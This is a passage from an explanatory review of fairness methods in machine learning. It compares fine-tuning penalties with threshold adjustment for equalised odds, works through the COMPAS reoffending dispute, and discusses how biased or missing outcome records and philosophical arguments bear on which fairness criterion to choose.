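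Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested several penalties on large networks in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021). In one experiment, they fine-tuned an image model to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the gap between men and women in AUC (how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones) and averaged it over the five conditions.

| Training method | Gap on training images | Gap on validation images | Gap on test images |
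|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalised-odds penalty, calculated on the validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Penalty on the difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

They conclude that a penalty can make a network less fair than ordinary training does. But the test set has only 234 images, so the rise from 0.047 to 0.087 could easily be chance. On the validation set, which has about 45,000 images, the equalised-odds penalty made no difference. The penalty seems more likely to have had no effect than to have done harm, as we would expect from the argument above.

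Calculating the penalty on separate images should have avoided the problem, but it didn't. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted these images too, but in that case the gap on them should have shrunk, and it rose slightly. Their other explanation, that the penalty is a poor proxy for the gap they measured, fits better. The formula they print also mistakenly divides each group's false positives and missed positives by the size of the whole group, instead of by the number of people in it with negative and positive outcomes respectively. It would give a penalty of 0.12 to the model in the example of 200 applicants, even though that model meets equalised odds exactly.

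The penalty on the difference in loss narrowed the gap between men and women. It helped most for consolidation, but it also widened the differences between age groups there.

A face-recognition experiment shows more clearly that a fairness improvement may not carry over to new people. Cherepanova and colleagues changed the training so that the network had to separate women's faces more widely from one another. Men's lead in accuracy fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training data, but rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 on photographs of people the network had never seen.

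### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) offer a simple remedy. They train the whole network as usual, then freeze everything except the last layer. Using a small sample with equal numbers from each combination of outcome and group, they train a new last layer with an equalised-odds penalty. In the network they used, the last layer has only about a thousand of more than 11 million parameters. That is too few to fit every label, so error rates still differ between groups during training, and the penalty can reduce the difference.

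The main test was predicting whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair, with men and women as the groups. Only about 1% of the photographs show blond men. The gap is the difference between men and women in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Gap in training | Gap on new photographs | Weighted accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
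| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 91.4% |
| Last layer only | 0.308 | 0.327 | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced sample | 0.100 | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced sample and penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 89.2% |

The first row shows overfitting, with no gap in training and a gap of 50 percentage points on new data. Combining the balanced sample with the penalty cut this gap to 11 points and lowered accuracy by about two points. On a second set of faces, where the task was to predict whether someone is over 35, the same change reduced the gap from 0.141 to 0.026 and accuracy from 80.4% to 78.1%.

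The comparison changes several things at once, because the last-layer methods also used photographs that the whole network had not trained on. Mao and colleagues tried retraining other blocks of layers on the balanced sample. Every block except the input layer worked, and an early block usually did best. One of these blocks holds most of the network's parameters, so the last layer's small size can't fully explain why retraining it works. The balanced sample probably matters a good deal. It gives both groups the same base rate, which also corrects the flawed penalty formula that Mao and colleagues use as well.

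The experiment closest to ordinary fine-tuning started from a network pretrained on general photographs. Retraining its last layer to recognise blond hair left a gap of 0.412. Adding the balanced sample and the penalty reduced the gap to 0.062 but lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 84.1%.

### Low-rank adapters and random seeds

Low-rank adapters train more than the last layer but much less than the whole network, so they might treat groups differently from full fine-tuning. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared the two methods on image and language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They found individual cases where adapters made disparities worse but no consistent pattern, and in many cases adapters were at least as fair as full fine-tuning. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found problems with very small adapters. At lower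 ranks, accuracy was lower for under-represented groups, and models fine-tuned to be less toxic tended to keep the original model's toxicity. The paper suggests that a small adapter may not capture enough of the fine-tuning data. Neither result concerns training for equalised odds, but both give developers who use adapters a reason to compare several ranks and check the error rates in each group.

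Chance also affects the gap on new data. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 language models to recognise toxic text and compared texts that mention religion with texts that don't. They repeated the training with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layers. For one large model, the equalised-odds gap (the larger of the two differences) ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless texts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A small gap from a single training run may therefore be due to the seed.

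On the larger of the two datasets, adding more data kept shrinking the gap after accuracy had stopped improving, so a developer who stops collecting data when accuracy levels off may stop too early.

### How threshold adjustment works

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and adjust the rule that turns its scores into decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to do this when they introduced equalised odds. Suppose a model produces these rates at three cut-offs.

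| Cut-off | Group a: true positive rate | Group a: false positive rate | Group b: true positive rate | Group b: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The method has four steps:

1. For each group, plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The result is called an ROC curve. Here group a's curve lies above group b's, because the model predicts better for group a.
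2. Add the points that an employer can reach by choosing between two cut-offs at random. These fill the area between the curve and the diagonal, where selection is unrelated to the outcome.
3. Find the region that both groups can reach. In this example it is the area under group b's curve.
4. Within that region, choose the point with the lowest total cost, given how much a false positive and a missed positive each cost the employer.

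Suppose the best point is a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Group b reaches it with a cut-off of 0.5. No single cut-off gives these rates for group a, so the employer uses 0.7 with probability 0.75 and 0.3 with probability 0.25. The true positive rate is then 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 95% = 80%, and the false positive rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. The employer therefore selects everyone in group a who scores above 0.7, rejects everyone below 0.3, and selects a random quarter of those in between.

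With this adjustment, the employer finds only 40 of the 50 qualified people in group a, down from 45 with a cut-off of 0.5, and nothing changes for group b. Equal opportunity would require only a fixed cut-off for group a somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, with no random draw.

The employer needs a sample of people with recorded scores, groups and outcomes to set the cut-offs, and each new applicant's score and group to apply them. Most of the fine-tuning methods, by contrast, need the group only during training. A lender may not know applicants' groups, or the law may not allow it to use them this way.

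Hardt and colleagues also proved that adjustment is nearly as good as any other way of meeting equalised odds if the model's scores are close to the ideal score, which is the true probability of a positive outcome given the inputs and the group. Let d be the largest difference between the two scores' true or false positive rates, in any group and at any cut-off. If each mistake has a loss of at most 1, adjusting the model's scores gives an average loss at most 2√2 × d above the lowest that any decisions meeting equalised odds can achieve. For example, if d is 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.03. The bound is weak when the model's scores are poor.

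### Does fine-tuning beat threshold adjustment?

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, argue for changing the model. They start with a trained network and adjust its parameters to maximise balanced accuracy while keeping a chosen fairness gap below 0.05. Their simplest method multiplies every parameter by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times, and keeps the best version. Their most powerful method trains a second network to estimate the gap in each batch, then increases the main network's loss when the estimate is too high. They report that changing the parameters worked significantly better than three ways of adjusting a finished model's output, on data about defendants, incomes, bank customers and celebrity photographs.

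They acknowledge that the comparison favoured their own methods, which optimised the objective used for scoring and could change the parameters. Another reason for caution is that four of the six comparisons on tabular data measured demographic parity, which two of the three adjustment methods don't target. The photograph experiment, where the task was to detect whether people were smiling, also needs careful reading because the starting network had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Their strongest method raised this to about 0.91, but most of that gain must have come from learning the task.

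Baldini and colleagues applied two adjustment methods to their fine-tuned language models. For BERT, one method reduced the gap for religion from 0.18 to 0.08 and the gap for gender from 0.10 to 0.05, but the gap for race only from 0.10 to 0.09. In the best case, it halved the gap while lowering accuracy by 2%. The adjustment took seconds or minutes on a laptop, while fine-tuning the largest models took up to 24 hours on a specialised chip. Having to know the group is also less of an obstacle here, since a platform can look for mentions of religion in the text itself. These results show that adjustment works on fine-tuned language models, but Baldini and colleagues did not test whether it beats fine-tuning for fairness.

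The most thorough comparison is by Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, mostly from a US census survey. They point out that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers usually required threshold adjustment to close the gap completely while allowing other methods to leave a small one, and because they compared methods built on models of different quality.

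Giving every method the same tolerance fixes the first error. To fix the second, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each model, which means choosing the cut-offs for each group that make the model as accurate as possible, with no fairness condition. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 0.20, and a model trained for fairness is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.05, so neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are less informative than the first model's. The developer would then expect to do at least as well by adjusting the first model's cut-offs until its gap is 0.05.

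On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted its cut-offs for every level of tolerance. On new data, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models at every level, within the margin of error. Hardt helped invent the threshold method, so it matters that the code and detailed results are public and others can check them.

Training with a fairness method produced the model with the best scores on three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that one reason may be the extra computing time, since one such method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

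Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental set-up. Savani and colleagues made both of the errors that Cruz and Hardt describe, at least in part. They also used the equalised-odds adjustment from a toolkit called AIF360. According to Baldini and colleagues, who used the same toolkit, this version works from yes-or-no decisions. It changes some of them at random, so it can't distinguish a strong applicant from a borderline one. Cruz and Hardt adjusted the scores instead of the decisions.

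The kind of data may matter too. Standard methods for tabular data probably produce scores close to the ideal, so the theorem of Hardt and colleagues applies. Scores from a network fine-tuned on a few thousand images or texts may be much further from the ideal, especially for a small group, and better training could then help in ways that new cut-offs can't. For tabular data, the evidence favours adjustment when the group is known at the time of the decision. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, so the question is still open for those. A fair test would be to fine-tune the same model with and without an equalised-odds penalty, then unprocess both versions.

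### Language models and traditional methods on tabular data

In April 2026, Li and colleagues compared eight traditional fairness methods with eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini on six tasks, each pairing a dataset with a group attribute. The traditional methods had 52% smaller equalised-odds gaps on average, and their accuracy was 11% higher. The result on the income data held with four stronger models, including GPT-5, which has since been superseded.

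Fine-tuning made the language models much more competitive. The table shows equalised-odds gaps, which are the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. The last column is for fine-tuning on data that the researchers had altered to weaken correlations with the group.

| Task and groups | Traditional models, no fairness method | Equalised-odds adjustment | Adversary | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on altered data |
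|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.086 | 0.026 | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Income, race | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Reoffending, sex | 0.259 | 0.028 | 0.329 | 0.183 | 0.014 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.257 | 0.030 | 0.134 | 0.448 | 0.079 |
| Credit default, sex | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Credit default, age | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

Adjusting the output of traditional models left the smallest gap in five of the six rows but lowered accuracy, for example from 64.6% to 60.5% for reoffending and race. For income and sex, the adjusted models were 82.6% accurate, while the language model fine-tuned on altered data reached 87.1% with a slightly larger gap. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned language models have limited advantages over traditional methods. They did not fine-tune with a loss that targets equalised odds or adjust the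 cut-offs of a fine-tuned model, and either might have narrowed the language model's gaps further.

Li and colleagues also looked at why earlier studies of prompting had reported better results. Those studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each combination of group and outcome. They ran the same prompts on balanced and random samples of 512 people each. The demographic-parity gap was 138% larger on the random samples, and the equalised-odds gap was 36% larger.

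The first figure matches the theory. Balancing the sample gives both groups the same base rate, which narrows the gap in selection rates but should leave the equalised-odds gap unchanged apart from chance. For income and sex, the average equalised-odds gap was almost the same on both kinds of sample (0.070 and 0.071). For race, it rose from 0.061 on balanced samples to 0.107 on random ones, but a random sample of 512 people from this dataset contains only about a dozen non-white people with high incomes. The measured true positive rate for so few people varies a lot by chance, which tends to make the gap look larger. A balanced test set is therefore misleading about demographic parity, but it can give a more precise estimate of equalised odds.

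### Threshold adjustment across eight evaluations

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a widely used threshold-adjustment tool from the Fairlearn toolkit to data on defendants, incomes, law students, borrowers, farm businesses, patients and school pupils. The study has eight evaluations, two of which use the same law-school data, and 21 combinations of model and dataset. The tool measures the equalised-odds gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

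When the tool was set to target equalised odds, the gap on new data fell in 15 of the 21 cases. It fell in 12 of the 14 that began with a gap above 0.2, but in only 3 of the 7 that began below 0.08. For farm loans, one model's gap rose from 0.073 to 0.177. A developer whose model is already close to equalised odds may therefore do better not to adjust it.

Some of the measured gaps depended on very few people. The test data on defendants included seven Asian people and one Native American, and one model had an equalised-odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced that model's gap to 0.296.

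Besides imposing a fairness condition, the tool chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, while the original models used the standard cut-off. When it was set to demographic parity on consumer loans, one model went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to predicting it for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. Narla notes that the study can't separate the effect of the fairness condition from that of the new objective. Unprocessing the original models with the same objective would have separated the two.

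Threshold adjustment can also overfit. Narla chose the cut-offs using the same records that had trained the models. The random forests had fitted those records almost perfectly, so their scores on them gave little idea of the mistakes they would make on new people. On the school data, adjustment raised a random forest's demographic-parity gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training records and chose the cut-offs on those, the gap fell to 0.007. The other two types of model had fitted their training records less closely, and for them the separate records gave smaller improvements, perhaps because there were fewer records for choosing the cut-offs.

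## Deployed systems: COMPAS and outcomes recorded with bias

Most of the experiments described so far treated recorded outcomes as true, but records can be wrong more often for one group than for another. This matters a great deal for COMPAS, the risk tool at the centre of the best-known dispute about equalised odds.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, an American company now called equivant, developed COMPAS to predict reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a 137-item questionnaire when they arrived in jail. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items concern a person's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score. The software scored each defendant from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold people in jail before their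 trials.

In *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that COMPAS was biased against black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the evidence. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

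The main comparison covers 7,214 people and counts a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The positive outcome is a new arrest within two years. The table shows the results for black and white defendants, with some rates calculated from the published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
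| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − true positive rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those rated low who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. When the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The score for violent offences showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% and 18%. It was also a poor predictor, since only about a fifth of the people it rated medium or high risk were later arrested for a violent offence.

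Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity, and that COMPAS passed it. Other critics of the article preferred calibration, which they said COMPAS also satisfied. ProPublica's own figures largely support Northpointe's reply: among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The small remaining differences count against the charge of bias, because black defendants were arrested again more often than white defendants with the same rating.

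Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's analyses found COMPAS less accurate than the company's own study did. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that this analysis could account for time, so it properly included people with less than two years of follow-up.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem with the data. The reporters had excluded people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. The dataset therefore contains too many reoffenders, and correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. The error rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but PPV does. If the extra reoffenders had typical scores, the overall PPV would fall from 61% to about 52%.

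### How both sides could be right

The recorded odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Chouldechova's identity implies that if COMPAS had had the same PPV and true positive rate in both groups, its false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The actual ratio was 1.9. It was higher mainly because COMPAS identified 72% of the black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white defendants who did. A different cut-off for each group could have reduced that part of the gap, so the base rates explain much but not all of what ProPublica found.

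If COMPAS had given black defendants the same error rates as white defendants, 70% of the black defendants rated medium or high risk would have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants with those ratings. Northpointe could then have objected that the same rating meant different things for black and white defendants, and that courts were detaining white defendants on weaker evidence.

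Narla lists COMPAS among the three datasets that researchers most often use to test fairness methods. Every equalised-odds gap they report for COMPAS is measured against arrest records.

### What an arrest record leaves out

ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if the county had a record of a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some minor local offences and arrests for missing a court date. Northpointe's definition was similar. Someone who commits a crime and avoids arrest therefore counts as not reoffending, while someone the police arrest by mistake counts as reoffending.

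This would matter less if the police made such mistakes equally often in every group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, cite evidence that arrest rates for some offences differ greatly between groups that commit them about equally often. The inputs to a risk score can also be biased, since, as Berk and colleagues point out, a person's criminal record can reflect earlier unjust treatment.

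Suppose that white defendants really reoffended as often as black defendants, 51% of the time, but the police did not catch the additional reoffenders. About 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest would then have reoffended. If COMPAS had rated 52% of them medium or high risk, as it did the white reoffenders whom the police caught, the corrected false positive rate for white defendants would be 16% instead of 23%, and their PPV would be 77% instead of 59%. The racial gap in false positive rates would be wider than ProPublica reported, and Northpointe's defence would fail, because a medium or high rating would mean a much higher risk of reoffending for white defendants than for black ones.

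The answer changes if the missing offenders are unusual, as they could be if police mainly overlook people with few previous arrests and low scores. If COMPAS had rated all 296 low risk, the false positive rate for white defendants would be 29%, and the gap would be narrower than reported. We can't tell from the arrest records which of these cases is closer to the truth.

ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same previous crimes and later reoffending. But ProPublica again measured reoffending by arrests, so this comparison has the same problem.

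### A gap that exists only in the records

Label bias matters more for equalised odds than for demographic parity because equalised odds compares error rates across groups among people with the same recorded outcome. If some outcomes are recorded wrongly, the comparison mixes people whose true outcomes differ.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 40 in each group are qualified. The records are correct for group a, but in group b they wrongly list a random 20 of the 40 qualified applicants as unqualified. A model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. The table shows how it appears to perform in group b when measured against the records.

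| Group b | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 32 | 16 |
| Unqualified | 60 | 80 |
| Unqualified and selected | 12 | 28 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Of the 28 apparent false positives, 12 are unqualified people and 16 are qualified people wrongly recorded as unqualified. An auditor would see a false positive rate of 0.2 in group a and 0.35 in group b, and conclude that the model was too generous to group b.

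Fine-tuning against these records would make a model that treats the groups equally treat them unequally, because training would try to remove a gap that exists only in the records. To match group a's recorded rates exactly, the model would have to select 16 of the 80 people in group b whom the records show as unqualified. All 16 would be the qualified people who were misrecorded, so the model could select no unqualified people from group b, while still selecting 12 from group a. Few models could do that, so the fine-tuned model would probably also reject qualified people from group b or select more unqualified people from group a.

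If p is the true base rate and v is the share of qualified people whom the records show as unqualified, the recorded false positive rate is

[(1 − p) × FPR + p × v × TPR] / [(1 − p) + p × v]

This is a weighted average of the true false positive rate and the true positive rate. It is too high for any useful model, and improving the model doesn't fix this. A perfect model would select all 40 qualified people in group b and appear to have a false positive rate of 20/80, or 0.25, compared with zero in group a. Equalised odds measured on these records therefore rules out the perfect model, which it would permit if the records were accurate.

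Demographic parity is unaffected in this example because the model selects 44 people from each group, whatever the records contain. An auditor therefore won't find a false gap, but a model trained on wrong labels may still choose the wrong 44 people.

Equal opportunity can also be checked here, because the recorded qualified people are a random half of all the qualified people. The check fails if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the records include only the 20 strongest of 40 qualified candidates, and the model selects 19 of those 20 and 13 of the 20 omitted. The actual true positive rate is still 32/40, or 0.8, but the rate calculated from the records is 19/20, or 0.95.

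### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

A decision can prevent an outcome from being recorded. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a defendant in jail has little opportunity to reoffend and be rearrested. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, criticises fairness methods for assuming that every outcome can be recorded.

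This can produce a false gap even when every existing record is accurate. Suppose group b has 20 people who would repay, but the bank has lent only to the 10 strongest. A new model would approve those 10 and 6 of the others, a true positive rate of 80%. The bank's records contain only the first 10, so the rate appears to be 100%. If the bank has lent to everyone in group a and the model approves 80% of those who repaid, the records show a gap of 20 percentage points in favour of group b. Training to close it could lead the model to turn down good borrowers from group b.

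Kilbertus proposes learning the decisions directly, with rules that leave some of them to chance. The bank would then sometimes lend to people it would otherwise have rejected, and find out whether they repay. The bank loses money when they don't, and a court using such rules would release some defendants whom the tool rates as dangerous.

### A health tool that predicted costs

A record can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same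 score.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A standard check would have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that costs were equally predictable for black and white patients. For example, two patients might have the same illnesses, but the white patient's care will cost $12,000 and the black patient's will cost $8,000 because she has trouble seeing a doctor. A programme that accepts everyone with expected costs above $10,000 takes only the white patient. If the outcome is "costs more than $10,000", the decision is correct for both patients, and a model that predicted every patient's costs this well would meet equalised odds exactly.

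No fairness penalty based on cost could have repaired the tool, because cost was the wrong outcome to predict. The developer needed a better one, such as the number of active chronic conditions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers check, before they build anything, whether their prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. Comparing possible outcomes need not require much data. The researchers who noted that costs were equally predictable used a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to test a method for choosing between chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs.

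### Hiring data that only looked fair

Researchers can rarely measure how biased a set of records is, because nobody has the true outcomes. Audit studies come closer than most data to measuring this bias. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in only one attribute, such as age, so any consistent difference in the responses is due to that attribute.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses an audit study that sent over 40,000 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, aged about 30, and 14% of the older ones, aged 49 to 66. The résumés were comparable, so fair employers would have called back both groups equally often.

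They trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm automating its screening might, and selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. They then tried a common repair, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both groups had the same callback rate. To test it, they compared the false positive rates of younger and older applicants, first using the employers' decisions as the true outcomes and then using corrected labels. The table gives the results for a random forest, a standard method for tabular data. A positive gap means the model favours younger applicants.

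| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' decisions | Employers' decisions | 0.038 |
| Equalised callback rates | Employers' decisions | −0.031 |
| Equalised callback rates | Corrected labels | 0.042 |
| Corrected labels | Corrected labels | 0.017 |

The repair seemed to have overcorrected slightly in favour of older applicants when judged by the employers' decisions, but the same model still favoured younger applicants when judged by the corrected labels. For a neural network, the gap on the corrected labels was 0.095. Sariola and colleagues also roughly doubled the difference in callback rates by removing older applicants with callbacks from the data. The repaired random forest then had a gap of −0.038 on the employers' decisions and 0.133 on the corrected labels.

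To correct the labels, they used a model to estimate how much being younger raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates matched. The published counts imply about 400 changes in each direction, or 2% of all the labels, which was enough to reverse the apparent direction of the bias.

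The corrected labels can't be treated as ground truth either, because the audit study shows how many labels to change but not which ones. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of the applicants' quality. Their published procedure also seems to contain a mistake. For older applicants, it starts with those for whom being younger would have made the least difference, although the stated aim is to correct the decisions in which age was decisive. The evidence from the smallest gap in the table is partly circular, since the same procedure produced both the training labels and the test labels. The models were also poor at predicting callbacks, with an AUC just under 0.6. The experiment provides much better evidence that biased test labels can hide a gap than it does that this correction removes one.

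### When a fairness constraint recovers the right model

Fairness constraints can help even when the recorded outcomes are biased. Blum and Stangl proved that under some kinds of bias, training for equal opportunity on the biased records produces the model that predicts the true outcomes most accurately.

Suppose the best possible model selects 100 people from group b, of whom 90 are qualified, and the records wrongly list a random half of the 90 as unqualified. The records then list 45 of the 100 as qualified and 55 as unqualified. A model makes fewer errors against these records if it rejects all 100, so ordinary training may produce a model that rejects everyone in group b.

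Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejects everyone in group b has a true positive rate of zero there and so must also reject everyone in group a. If group a is three times as large, the best model selects 300 people from it, of whom 270 are qualified. Rejecting all 300 would raise the number of errors among them from 30 to 270, to avoid 10 recorded errors in group b. The best model satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records, because random mislabelling leaves the true positive rate unchanged.

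The full theorem also allows some of group b's records to be missing, at different rates for qualified and unqualified people. If group b makes up at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, equal opportunity recovers that model as long as some of group b's qualified people are labelled correctly.

Equalised odds can't do this when the labels are wrong, because it rules out the best model, just as it did with the perfect model above. But it succeeds under similar conditions when the only problem is that qualified people from group b are missing at random. The error rates then stay the same, much as ProPublica's hardly changed when its dataset contained too many reoffenders. A developer therefore needs to know whether the data contain wrong outcomes or are missing people.

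Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails under both kinds of bias. They are right about missing people, whose absence changes the selection rates, but appear to be wrong about pure mislabelling, which removes nobody from the data. In their model, the best classifier selects the same share of both groups, so it also satisfies demographic parity on the mislabelled records, and the argument against rejecting everyone in group b still holds.

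These results depend on strong assumptions. The true base rates must be equal, the best model must make errors at the same rate in both groups, and the mislabelling must be random among qualified people. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is already fair and robust and that the bias meets certain conditions. In the COMPAS dispute, equal true reoffending rates would remove most of the conflict between the two sides' criteria, but the two sides could not have settled from arrest records whether those rates were equal.

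If the developer knows that mislabelling is the only problem, giving more weight to group b's recorded positives until its base rate matches group a's also recovers the best model. But if records are missing too, the base rates can match even when many labels are wrong. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, including 50 of the 200 people in group b. The records mislabel 25 of those 50 as unqualified and omit 100 of the 150 unqualified people. Of the 100 records that remain, 25 show a qualified person, the same 25% as in group a. Reweighting would change nothing, although half of the qualified people in group b are mislabelled.

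## Arguments, surveys and law on which criterion to choose

ProPublica and Northpointe judged COMPAS by fairness criteria that conflict when base rates differ, so even perfect records of who reoffended would not have ended their dispute. Philosophers and lawyers have since argued over which criterion, if any, fairness requires.

### Whether a higher false positive rate wrongs anyone

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's main example, a teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and in both sections, 80% of the papers given a B deserve one.

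| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the same teacher would have graded his paper in the same way. The general argument has three premises:

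1. Being in a group with a higher false positive rate gives a person no reason to prefer the other group.
2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.
3. If nobody can complain of this, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise, and whether that premise holds depends on what we keep fixed when we imagine Filbert in the other section. Suppose every paper that gets a B looks 80% likely to deserve one, while the papers that get an A look 10% likely to deserve a B in section 1 and 40% likely in section 2. These figures reproduce the whole table. Filbert's paper looks like a B paper and would look the same in section 1, so he would get a B there too. The error rates differ only because the A papers in section 2 are harder to recognise.

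Unlike a discussion section, race can affect what is in a person's file. A black defendant who would not reoffend might have had a shorter arrest record, and so a lower score, if he had been white, which gives him a reason to prefer the other group. Long would call this a complaint about biased arrest data, which is a separate problem from the false positive rate. That seems right, but it means the first premise is safest when group membership does not influence the model's inputs, which is rarely true of race or sex.

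Long's second argument is that if unequal false positive rates were unfair, we would always have at least some reason to equalise them. When scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equalising them generally means setting a higher cut-off for the group with the higher base rate. But if a government gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, this would mean refusing money to some black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk.

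Equalising the rate of false negatives, where someone who should have been paid is refused, would also make the money harder for black defendants to get, or easier for white defendants, because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for black defendants. A defender of equal error rates therefore can't answer Long by saying that false negatives are the serious mistake here. Long's argument works well against the claim that error rates should be equal everywhere, but it is weaker against the claim that they should be equal only in decisions that burden people, such as detention.

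Long would set the cut-off by the harm each mistake does. If correct decisions cost nothing, a court should detain a defendant when the probability of rearrest is above

harm of needless detention / (harm of needless detention + harm of a wrong release)

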